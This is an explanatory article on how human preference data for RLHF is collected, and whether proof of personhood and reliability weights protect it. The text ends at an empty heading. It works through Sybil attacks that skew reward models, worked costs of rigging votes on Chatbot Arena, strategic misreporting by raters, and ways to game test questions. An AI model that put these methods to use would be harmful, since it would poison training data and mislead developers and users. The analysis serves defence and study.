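# Proof of personhood and the quality of human feedback data

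## How preference data is collected and what proof of personhood certifies

Proof of personhood is a check that an online account belongs to a real person who holds no other account in the same system. It need not reveal who that person is. The term comes from blockchain communities, where anonymous members wanted to vote without anyone voting twice. The check is meant to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party gains extra influence by running many accounts that pass for different people.

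Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. These people, called raters, are usually paid to work remotely through accounts on labelling platforms, so the developer who buys the judgments sees the accounts but not the people using them. A platform can check that each account has one real person behind it, and it can give more weight to raters with a good record. It is hard to say directly whether these measures improve the data or introduce new biases and new ways to cheat, because no published experiment appears to have trained one model on judgments from verified raters and another on judgments from unverified raters with everything else equal. The available evidence is indirect and comes from theory, platform reports, measurements of survey fraud and training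 experiments on related questions.

### From a comparison to a training signal

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training chatbots, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side, each by a different model, and asks which is better. Raters make the same kind of comparison. Developers ask for comparisons because nobody has written a formula for a good answer, and because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

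The rater often marks the choice on a scale. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, with no option for a tie. The Anthropic researchers, like others, then kept only which response won. If both responses contain errors, the rater picks the better one, and a model can still learn from the choice.

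Vendors collect preference data under commercial contracts with deadlines. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the data in the early batches because of poor quality. The responses being compared should also come from the model in training or a closely related one, since other models write differently. A developer therefore has to keep buying new comparisons and cannot simply reuse an old, carefully vetted set.

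*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. First, raters compare responses. Second, where several raters saw the same pair, the developer combines their judgments, for example by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, which gives any response a score. Fourth, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

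Turning choices into scores takes a little mathematics. The canonical method, according to the reward-model chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives from the Bradley-Terry model of preference. If response A has score rA and response B has score rB, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, by minimising −log P(chosen over rejected) across all comparisons.

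The formula has no term for the rater, so it treats a comparison the same way regardless of who made it, and a person with ten accounts has ten times the influence. Surprising choices also have more effect than expected ones. When A's score leads B's by 2, another vote for A widens the gap with a force of 0.12, while a vote for B narrows it with a force of 0.88. A careless click on an easy pair therefore has about seven times the effect of a careful one.

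Bad labels do more harm when they all favor the same kind of response. Suppose a fifth of all labels are coin flips. A true lead of 2 for A then shows up as a lead of about 1.4, so A still comes out ahead. Now suppose that people split evenly between A and B, but a fifth of the labels come from one operator whose accounts always pick the longer response. The longer response then shows a lead of about 0.4 on every such pair. More data will average out the coin flips but not the operator's preference for longer responses.

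Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the model was a tool for matching players in games, and that it does not obviously suit language models when raters compare so few of the possible pairs. One bad referee hardly changes a tournament ranking because each player meets many opponents, but a response may be compared only once, by one rater, and any correction has to come from other raters' choices on similar responses.

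Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each score with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen earlier copy. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the same pairs as RLHF, so Coyne treats almost everything about the role of raters as common to both.

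### Human judgments beside AI feedback in 2026

A developer can also ask a language model which of two responses is better. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert puts the 2026 price of such a label at under one cent, compared with one dollar to more than ten dollars for a human label. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback has become the default. Nobody has worked out the best balance between human and AI labels across all domains, and the balance used for the latest commercial models is not public.

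AI developers still use human labels. Anthropic (2026) reports in the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Academic studies find that AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, because people make different mistakes, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias, because a model repeats its mistakes. Some of the better methods for combining the two send the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

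The work is also changing. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, describes hundreds of workers on one project writing model answers and then long lists of criteria for a good answer. Mercor, which hired them, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One worker was next assigned ordinary rating work there, judging chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Demand in China has also moved from simple labelling towards tasks, simulated environments and automatic checkers, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (虎嗅网, 2026).

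The rater's identity still matters as much. Higher pay gives people more reason to pretend to be lawyers. Developers may use one list of criteria to grade many answers, so an impostor's mistakes in that list can spread further than a single bad comparison would. And if developers buy human labels mainly for cases where they distrust AI feedback, a rater who secretly asks a chatbot gives them the AI feedback they were trying to avoid.

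### What a "verified rater" may or may not be

The phrase "verified rater" runs together six separate properties. Each can fail while the others hold, or very nearly.

1. The account belongs to a real person. This is the hardest to break alone, because the other properties presuppose a person. The nearest case is a software agent that runs one account and makes the choices a careful human might have made. The labels look fine, but nobody preferred anything.
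2. That person has only one account. A conscientious rater opens five accounts to get round a daily task limit and does all the work personally. Where the developer believes it has five opinions on a pair, it has one.
3. The account holder did the work. A rater passes every check and then lets a cousin of the same age, town and ability use the account for a share of the pay. This is account renting. The labels may be as good as before, but the platform's record now describes the wrong person.
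4. The judgment is the rater's own. A capable rater reads both responses attentively, asks a chatbot which is better and submits its pick. The developer has paid at least a hundred times the going rate for AI feedback.
5. The rater was attentive and competent. An honest rater who cannot program compares two pieces of code and prefers the one with tidier comments. A spam rater, who submits labels without doing the task at all, can likewise be a real person with a single account.
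6. The pool represents the people it stands for. A thousand diligent raters from one city decide which jokes would offend users around the world.

Proof of personhood covers the first two entries on this list, and its best-developed version is the personhood credential. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a digital credential that an issuer gives each person at most once. Its holder can prove to a website that they are a person and have not used the credential there before, without disclosing anything else. A tax authority, for instance, could issue one to everyone with a tax number but would be unable to trace how it is used. Each issuer applies the limit separately, so a person may be able to open more than one account on a platform that accepts several issuers, but the number is still capped.

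Identity verification ties an account to a named legal person, usually through a document and a selfie. It establishes who the rater is, whereas proof of personhood establishes only that the rater is a person who has not already signed up. Adler and colleagues object that document checks collect more than a website needs to know that a person is present. They also consider the checks increasingly easy to fool, since AI tools can produce a selfie that matches the face on a driving licence, and fraudsters can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. But a labelling platform may have uses for the extra information, such as looking up a law licence, running a background check (Mercor required one of the worker in the 凤凰网 feature) or recruiting by age and country. A personhood credential alone allows none of this, although Adler and colleagues note that a holder could combine it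 with other credentials, such as proof of a degree or of residence.

Both checks take place at a single moment, before the work is done. Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", where people verify themselves and then hand the account to an AI system, and they want credentials to expire or require fresh checks to limit this. Their main defence is that the damage stays small, because a swindler with one verified dating profile can do less than a swindler with a thousand. That defence is weaker for preference data. Each rater has their own reason to let a chatbot do the job, since it is quicker and the pay is the same, and a limit of one account per person does not stop them.

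A reliability weight sets how much a rater's judgments count, and is estimated from the rater's past work or agreement with other raters. In the Bradley-Terry calculation, it can multiply the loss for each of that rater's comparisons. It is the only one of the tools aimed at attention and competence, and it does little for the other properties. Because the weight depends on the labels and not on who produced them, a bot that answers sensibly gets a high weight, as does a rater who copies a good chatbot.

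| Property | Proof of personhood | Identity verification | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real person holds the account | Yes, at enrolment | Yes, unless the document or selfie is fake | No |
| The person has one account | Yes, per issuer | If the platform compares records across accounts | No |
| The holder did the work | Only as far as repeat checks reach | Only at the moment of a check | No |
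| The judgment is the rater's own | No | No | No, and they may reward chatbot answers |
| The rater was attentive and competent | No | No, though a name permits a check of qualifications | In part |
| The pool is representative | No | Supplies age and country for sampling | No, and they may work against it |

Proof of personhood can still help systems that weight raters by reputation. Raters can escape a low weight by opening a new account with a clean record, unless each person is limited to one account. Adler and colleagues count keeping banned users from returning among the chief benefits of personhood credentials.

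### What counts as better data

Whether any of these properties is worth paying for depends on the role raters play. Coyne, a researcher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension approach, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to settle, and the designers can overrule them at will. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they counted it against applicants for the rating work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

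Raters who provide evidence instead tell the designers something they do not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or a community's opinion, such as whether a song lyric is offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant in this category. The researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor.

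Raters with authority count because of who they are. They form a kind of small legislature, a random or representative sample of the public, whose decision gives the developer a reason to act even when there is no correct answer. A single rater lacks this authority, and the developer has to consent to the arrangement, though Coyne concedes that this consent is seldom explicit. One of his examples is jury learning, a 2022 method from Gordon and colleagues that models each rater separately and lets the practitioner choose which groups decide and in what proportions. The example fits awkwardly because a jury that the practitioner picks is not random. Raters with real authority seem to be rare in practice.

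Coyne explains what each role implies for expertise, agreement and representativeness. He does not discuss duplicate accounts, so the uniqueness column below is inferred from his definitions.

| Role of raters | One account per person | Expertise | Agreement | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Minor | Skill at applying the designers' standards | With the designers, it is the test of quality | Beside the point |
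| Evidence about facts | Needed for independent errors | Decisive | A sign that raters are converging on the truth | Varied experience helps, exact proportions do not |
| Evidence about a community's views | Needed, as in a poll | Unnecessary, except in reading the community | Misleading, since disagreement is part of the finding | Essential |
| Authority | Essential, as in a vote | Gives no extra claim | Not to be expected | The source of the raters' standing |

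Uniqueness matters least under extension because the designers can compare raters' labels with their own. If a rater judges as the designers would, it makes little difference how many accounts the rater has, and if not, the comparison will show it. For questions of fact, asking several people helps to the extent that their errors are independent. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If one person holds three of the five accounts, that person always decides the majority, and the figure falls to 70%. In a poll or a vote, a duplicate account does damage however well its owner judges, because it counts one person's view twice.

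Reliability weights run into the same divide. Doubling the weight of an accurate rater is sensible when the question is a dose and amounts to a second vote when the question is political. (Weights by group are another matter: Coyne allows that the evidence and authority roles may call for them where a minority has very different preferences from the majority.)

A single dataset can hold questions of all these kinds. Coyne would have designers decide a chatbot's tone, people with the relevant knowledge answer questions about doses, and a sample of the community judge offensive lyrics. He would let the public decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, even though who won is a matter of fact, because refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. He advises running a separate process for each kind of question. Developers mostly do not, and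 their instructions often leave the rater's role unspecified. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could have judged by company policy, their own views or their community's standards. Coyne suspects that this vagueness explains some of the low agreement between raters in published work. If he is right, weighting raters by their agreement with others penalizes some who were competently answering a different question.

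He also warns against selecting raters for agreement with the designers and then presenting their data as the public's judgment, which he considers flatly inconsistent. Proof of personhood could make that mistake easier, because a pool of unique, verified humans looks like an electorate even though it includes only people who wanted the work and whom the platform did not remove for disagreeing too often.

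## What one account per person guarantees in theory

A labelling platform cannot enforce a limit of one account per person with software alone, for instance by setting every new account a test. John Douceur of Microsoft Research explained why in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He imagined a computer that receives messages from strangers over a network and has to work out how many different strangers there are. It can test the strangers itself, or it can let strangers it has already accepted vouch for new ones.

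A test has to use up something scarce, such as computing power. Even if everyone takes the test at the same moment, an attacker with ten times the power of the weakest honest participant can pass for ten participants. If people take it at different times, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and pass for any number of people. If the system instead admits anyone whom three members vouch for, an attacker who gets three false members in can use them to admit as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that he considered unrealistic for a large network.

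A qualification test for raters has the same weakness, since one capable person can take it repeatedly under different names. Puzzles meant to stop bots are no better because, as Adler and colleagues note, bots already send them to human solvers for a fraction of a cent each.

Extra accounts also let people escape a bad record. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a game in which strangers are repeatedly paired at random and each can cooperate or cheat. Players see the history attached to a name, but anyone can freely drop a name and take a new one. A cheat can therefore always look like a newcomer, and established players can deter cheating only by treating all newcomers badly for a while. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this one. A labelling platform does something similar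 when it starts new raters on test tasks or gives their judgments little weight, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

They discussed two solutions. One is an entry fee, which lets members trust newcomers at once but shuts out people who have little to gain from joining. The other is a free pseudonym that nobody can replace. A trusted party issues one to each person, and encryption keeps that party from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Personhood credentials use the same idea.

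### Where the evidence of uniqueness comes from

Douceur's central authority needs a source of evidence. Adler and colleagues rely on two limits of AI systems, which they considered unable in 2024 to pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. Cryptography protects a credential once it exists, but whether one person can get two depends on the offline check. There are four main ways to arrange that check.

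| Method | What it assumes | How one person could get a second account |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Bodies differ measurably, and the scanner sees a live person | Fool or tamper with a scanner |
| In-person events | Nobody can be in two places at once | Attend two events at different times, or get an organizer to invent attendees |
| Social vouching | Members vouch only for real people they know | Collude with a few members who vouch for invented people |
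| Government ID | The state gives each person one number or document | Use a second nationality, a stolen document or a corrupt official |

The best-known biometric system belongs to World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. New users look into an Orb, a football-sized device that photographs their irises. Nusca (2026) reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that World encrypts the result so that the company cannot read it and keeps no central database of individuals. For later checks, an app uses the phone's camera to compare the user with the encrypted record.

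The system still has to keep some trace of earlier scans, because a uniqueness check compares each newcomer with everyone who enrolled before. This demands much more accuracy than unlocking a phone, which compares one person with one record. If a scanner wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons, and 10 million people have enrolled, about 1% of honest newcomers will look like duplicates. At one false match in a million, almost all of them will. This is a reason to scan irises rather than faces. But iris scanning requires people to travel to a device, and World has had trouble persuading everyday internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In a release on Business Wire, the company reported more than 450 million uses of World ID, but this figure does not show how many people have enrolled.

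In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", in-person events that need no scanner and give each attendee one token. The events must take place everywhere at the same time because, as Douceur noted, someone who can take the test twice can pass for two people. Attendees must also come back regularly, since otherwise others could use the tokens of people who have died or lost interest. A platform that needs raters in forty countries within a week would struggle to organize such events.

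Vouching is cheaper and works at a distance. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare videos, partly relies on it. Careful versions analyze the whole network of vouches rather than just counting them, and assign less trust to clusters of accounts that few outsiders vouch for. Such a cluster may consist of fake accounts created by an attacker, but it may also be the first real users from a country where the site was unknown.

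A large share of the world's population already has government documents. Adler and colleagues note that an issuer need not meet applicants in person, because passport holders must have already gone through in-person steps to get their passports. They mention British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant existing system. The weakness of relying on government documents is that a state can invent citizens and refuse papers to real ones. Adler and colleagues also warn that a government might compel websites to hand over records, and they want credentials designed so that such records would not reveal who did what. They prefer several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out.

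### A personhood credential step by step

Adler and colleagues leave the choice of cryptography open. The steps below follow one common construction, for a rater who joins a labelling platform.

1. **Enrolment.** The rater shows the issuer some evidence, such as a passport. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential.
2. **Issuance.** The rater's phone picks a long random number, the secret, and keeps it. It sends the issuer a scrambled version, from which nobody can work back to the secret, and the issuer adds the scrambled version to a public list. The issuer now knows that this person has a credential but does not know the secret.
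3. **A pseudonym for the platform.** When the rater signs up, the phone scrambles the secret together with the platform's name. The same secret and the same platform always produce the same result. A different platform's name produces a result that looks unrelated.
4. **The zero-knowledge proof.** The phone sends the pseudonym with a mathematical proof that it comes from a secret whose scrambled version is on the issuer's list. The proof convinces the platform that this is true without revealing which entry on the list is the rater's.
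5. **The limit.** The platform checks the proof and looks for the pseudonym among those it has already seen. If the pseudonym is there, the rater already has an account or has lost one to a ban.

If *s* is the secret and *H* is the scrambling function, the list holds *H*(*s*), the platform receives *H*(*s*, platform), and the proof shows that both come from the same *s*. A person with one secret can therefore make only one pseudonym per platform. The platform can also allow more accounts, such as three per credential, by having the phone include a number from one to three in the calculation.

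Adler and colleagues require that this privacy hold even if platforms and issuers pool their records. But developers often buy preference data from more than one vendor, and a person who works for two of them has two pseudonyms and looks like two people. A rater whom one vendor has banned for spam also starts at the next with a clean record. The developer could have all its vendors use a single name in step 3, which would restore the limit across the whole dataset but would also let the vendors link their raters. Paid raters have less anonymity to lose than anonymous forum users, since a platform that pays by bank transfer usually learns their names.

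### Delegating the proof to an AI agent

Adler and colleagues listed delegation among the main benefits of personhood credentials, which could let an AI assistant show that it acts for a real person. World now offers this through AgentKit, a toolkit it launched in March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes how verified people use it to delegate their World ID to what the company calls a "human-backed agent". In a post on 2 October, World discussed how people might delegate proofs to AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Later that month it announced a package for banks that combines AgentKit with other existing products, as FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) explains.

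The person needs a verified World ID and a supported agent. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI* lists the coding agents Claude Code and Codex among the supported ones. The person links the ID to the agent with a key, and the agent can then present the proof by itself.

Such a proof still shows that one verified person stands behind the request, and a website can count how much that person has used. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer gives ticket sales as an example. A site can limit tickets per human even if agents do the buying, so a person gains nothing by sending fifty agents. That is enough for ticket sales, because it doesn't matter who fills in the form.

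With preference data, the buyer is paying for the person's judgment. If a labelling platform accepted delegated proofs, a rater could have an agent compare the responses, and the platform would still correctly record one verified human with one account. The rater's influence would still be limited, but the labels would be AI feedback. Refusing delegated proofs would help only a little, since a rater can still ask a chatbot in secret.

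Platforms also have to check which proof they are accepting. World reserves its "Proof of Human", which is meant to show that a user is unique, for people who have visited an Orb. Everyone else can use "Proof of Presence", which needs only a quick phone check.

### One hundred accounts out of a thousand

To see how much a limit on accounts can achieve, suppose 900 honest raters compare responses A and B, and 55% prefer A. One operator controls another 100 accounts and votes for B with all of them. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two responses' reward scores is the logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B.

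| Who votes | For A | For B | A's share | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 honest raters only | 495 | 405 | 55.0% | +0.20 |
| With an operator holding 100 accounts | 495 | 505 | 49.5% | −0.02 |
| With the operator limited to 1 account | 495 | 406 | 54.9% | +0.20 |
| With the operator limited to 3 accounts, one per issuer | 495 | 408 | 54.8% | +0.19 |
| With 100 real people whom the operator pays | 495 | 505 | 49.5% | −0.02 |

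(In practice most pairs get only a few votes, so it is better to think of these as votes on many similar pairs, such as a short answer against a long one.)

Training magnifies the small change from +0.20 to −0.02. RLHF usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model, and DPO has one built in. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of writing A over B by exp(gap/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a common choice in DPO, and the original model wrote A and B equally often, the trained model writes A 88% of the time when trained on the honest votes alone and 45% of the time when the operator's 100 accounts are included.

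Limiting each person to one account removes nearly all of this damage, and a limit of three removes almost as much. This supports Adler and colleagues' view that a small, fixed number of credentials per person is good enough.

The number of accounts an operator needs depends on how divided the honest raters are. If a share *p* of them prefers A, the operator must control more than 1 − 1/(2*p*) of all accounts to reverse the result. This threshold is 9% when honest opinion splits 55/45, 29% when it splits 70/30 and 44% when it splits 90/10. An operator would struggle to make a model prefer gibberish, but could much more easily change its preference on a contested question of tone or politics.

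Proof of personhood cannot change the last row of the table, because the 100 paid people are real and each has one account. The operator can get by with fewer people by paying those who already work on the platform. Reversing the result takes 91 new votes for B but only 46 honest A voters who agree to switch, because each switch takes a vote from A and adds one to B. Such a campaign does not always need money. Adler and colleagues recall a public poll to name a Mountain Dew flavour, which the organizers took down after offensive suggestions rose to the top. A crowd of real pranksters with one vote each could produce the same result.

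### What an attack costs

Paying a hundred people is still more trouble than opening a hundred accounts, and a defender may settle for making an attack too expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) calculates the costs of such an attack on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site computes Bradley-Terry scores from the votes.

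An attacker who wants to promote one model first has to recognize its answers. The researchers, from Google and several universities, trained simple classifiers on the words in each answer, which identified a target model with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated attacks using records of 1.7 million real votes. In the simulation, lifting a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes. The attacker had to start about 206,000 comparisons to cast them, because the site chooses models at random and the target seldom came up. The site's operators told the researchers they knew of no real attempt.

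The cost of an attack has three parts:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price per account + N × cost per action + cost of the classifier

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, and m is the number one account can perform before it reaches a limit or gets banned. The brackets mean rounding up. The classifier cost about $440, which would be nearly all of the attacker's total cost on a site with no defences.

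On a labelling platform the operator may not need a classifier at all. Anyone can see which of two responses is longer. Suppose the operator wants 10,000 judgments and has a script that makes them for a cent each. With illustrative account prices, the total comes to:

| Account type | Judgments allowed per account | Accounts needed | Accounts cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, $0.10 | No limit | 1 | $0.10 | $100 |
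| Email address, $0.10 | 100 | 100 | $10 | $110 |
| Phone number, $2 | 100 | 100 | $200 | $300 |
| Proof of personhood, $50 | No limit | 1 | $50 | $150 |
| Proof of personhood, $50 | 100 | 100 | $5,000 | $5,100 |
| Proof of personhood, $50 | 50 | 200 | $10,000 | $10,100 |

Scarce accounts and a limit on each account achieve little unless they are combined. Proof of personhood makes accounts scarce because an operator who has used up one credential must get the next from another person. Phone numbers are a weaker substitute. X requires a unique one from contributors to Community Notes, its system for correcting posts, but Adler and colleagues consider phone numbers too easy to acquire to show that two holders are different people. These requirements place little burden on honest users, who already have a phone number or credential of their own. However, the leaderboard researchers warn that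 people may vote differently once they have to log in.

A limit on judgments is harder to impose on a labelling platform than on a public website. The researchers suggest basing the limit on how much ordinary users do, perhaps the median. But some people rate as a job and may make more than a hundred judgments a day, and they would go elsewhere if the limit were low.

Detecting bad accounts can serve the same purpose as setting a limit. If a platform detects a bad account after 100 judgments and permanently bans the attacker, then m is 100 for that attacker, while honest raters can continue. The researchers tested this by checking whether a user's votes would be unlikely for a typical user. The method caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but missed those who looked typical because they followed the published ranking in these cases. Publishing a slightly falsified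 ranking exposed the attackers who followed it, but also misled everyone else.

Unlike Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for free, a labelling platform pays for each judgment, so each action can earn the operator money instead of adding to the cost. If the platform pays $0.50 per judgment and the script costs one cent per action, the operator earns $0.49 each time. In the row with 100 personhood accounts at $50 each, this reduces the net cost from $5,100 to $100.

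The platform has in effect financed the attack through the wages it pays. In the real markets for such accounts, a holder who rents one out will want a share of those wages, which raises the price of the account.

The researchers concede that nobody can fully stop a rich adversary, who could simply hire many users to cast legitimate-looking votes.

### Real people who report strategically

The calculations so far assume that everyone except the operator reports what they think. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its setup, each rater cares about some features of a response more than others and wants the trained model to suit their own taste. The developer uses each rater's comparisons to estimate their preferences, then looks for the behaviour with the highest average reward across raters. A method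 is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others do.

An example with two raters shows the problem. The first rater values only detail, and the second values only warmth. Response A has half a unit of each, while response B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5, B's stays at 0.75, and the developer chooses B. The lie raises the first rater's reward from 0.5 to 0.75. In a similar example, the same lie also defeats a method that tries to maximize the reward of the worst-off rater.

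The damage can be much greater. Suppose 100 raters care mildly about accuracy, and one cares only whether responses mention a certain product. Response A is accurate. Response B is inaccurate and barely mentions the product, but it is full of emoji, which nobody cares about. The one rater claims to care only about emoji, as strongly as the system allows. With numbers that fit the proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the 100 honest raters give A a combined score of 0.990 and the false report gives B 0.995, so the developer picks B, whose true value to all the raters together is 0.1. Other choices of numbers can bring that value arbitrarily close to zero.

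The trick works because the honest raters' preferences are weak, while the liar's is as strong as possible and concerns a feature on which no other rater has an opposing preference. This is a worst case under a 2024 method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates a separate reward function for each rater and adds them up. In the simpler vote count above, one extra rater who always chose B moved A's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Raters still have an incentive to lie when everyone's comparisons are pooled. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that standard RLHF implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats. Under that rule, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

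A developer could instead use a method under which raters never gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any such method will in some cases achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. That limit is 10% for ten raters and 0.1% for a thousand.

The proof turns elections into RLHF problems. Each candidate becomes a possible response, and each voter becomes a rater who values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof RLHF method would then give a strategyproof way to run any election. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule can elect three or more different candidates and never rewards lying, it must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides.

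If the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, and everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last, the dictator's favourite still wins. It is worth 1 in total, while the second choice would have been worth almost *k*. A rule that can elect only two fixed candidates avoids dictatorship, but it fails when everybody wants a third. Choosing at random among such rules does not help either. Each rater may have a different favourite while all share the same second choice, and the lottery will seldom pick that second choice.

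Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof under an extra assumption. It estimates how much each rater cares about each feature, then takes the median across raters, where other methods take the average. Because the estimates are uncertain, it computes a range of plausible medians, scores each possible behaviour by the median least favourable to it, and picks the behaviour with the highest score.

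Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five raters' weights on length are −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 1. The average is −0.1, so a developer who used it would train for shorter responses. If one of the raters at 1 claims a weight of 100, the average rises to 19.7, but the median stays at 0.5. The raters at 1 could move the median only by claiming to like long responses less, which would move it away from what they want. The rater at 0.5 could raise it to 1 by exaggerating but would gain nothing, because under the extra assumption any positive median already leads the developer to make responses as long as the model can.

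The extra assumption is that the model can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. That is doubtful for real text, where more detail usually means more length. A rater can still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates may push a median across zero. The possible gain shrinks roughly as √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The gain also depends on how well each rater's comparisons cover the behaviours the model might end up with.

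The upper bound on the shortfall from the best possible average reward grows with √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*). More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second from growing, a developer with ten times as many raters would need a hundred times as many comparisons from each of them. The median is also not always a fair summary. If 40% of raters badly need plain language and the other 60% do not care, the median weight on plain language is zero.

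Uniqueness matters here too, because the median gives every account equal weight and anyone with enough accounts can move it. The guarantee also covers only a rater who decides alone whether to lie, not a group paid by the same party. When the only choice is between A and B, the median is the majority choice, and among the 1,000 accounts B wins by 505 to 495 whether the operator holds 100 of them or pays 100 people to use their own.

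## How raters are weighted by reliability and how the weights can be gamed

When each account gets one vote, a careless rater has as much influence as a careful one. Weighting raters by reliability can correct this, and platforms base the weights on four kinds of evidence.

| Source of the weight | What earns a high weight | A cheap way to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Buyers accepted the rater's past work | Work carefully for a while, then stop |
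| Hidden test questions | Right answers where the platform already knows the answer | Share a list of the test questions, or ask a chatbot |
| Agreement | The same answers as other raters | Run several accounts that answer alike |
| Vouching | Trusted members vouch for the rater | Persuade or pay a trusted member |

### Test questions and the log-odds weight

Test questions give the most direct measurement. Suppose a rater is right with probability *p*, whichever of two answers is correct. A vote for A from this rater is then *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if A is correct as if B is. When raters err independently, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the best guess at the correct answer comes from a weighted vote in which each rater has the weight

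w = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no rule makes fewer mistakes than weighting each vote by the log odds that the rater is right, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) recount in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has 0.41, so the more accurate rater outvotes five of the less accurate ones. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right 30% of the time has −0.85, so that rater's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

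Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption here. But the platform also has to estimate *p*, often from a short test. If a rater gets 14 of 20 questions right, the true accuracy could easily lie between 50% and 90%, so the weight could be anywhere from 0 to 2.20. A rater who gets five out of five has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. Someone guessing at random gets all five right once in 32 attempts, so an operator who opens 320 accounts can expect about ten perfect records and can abandon the rest. Limiting each person to one account prevents this. For short tests, the platform can also use *p* − ½ as the weight. That caps every weight at one half, but it prevents the platform from making full use of one outstanding rater.

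Preference data rarely has known correct answers. A developer that wants raters to apply its standards can compare their choices with its own, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a different test for unvetted chatbot users. The developer shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and treats users who prefer the better model's answers as more reliable. This test gives a lower score to a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's plainer style, and it will probably give a high score to a user who lets a chatbot choose.

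### Estimating reliability without known answers

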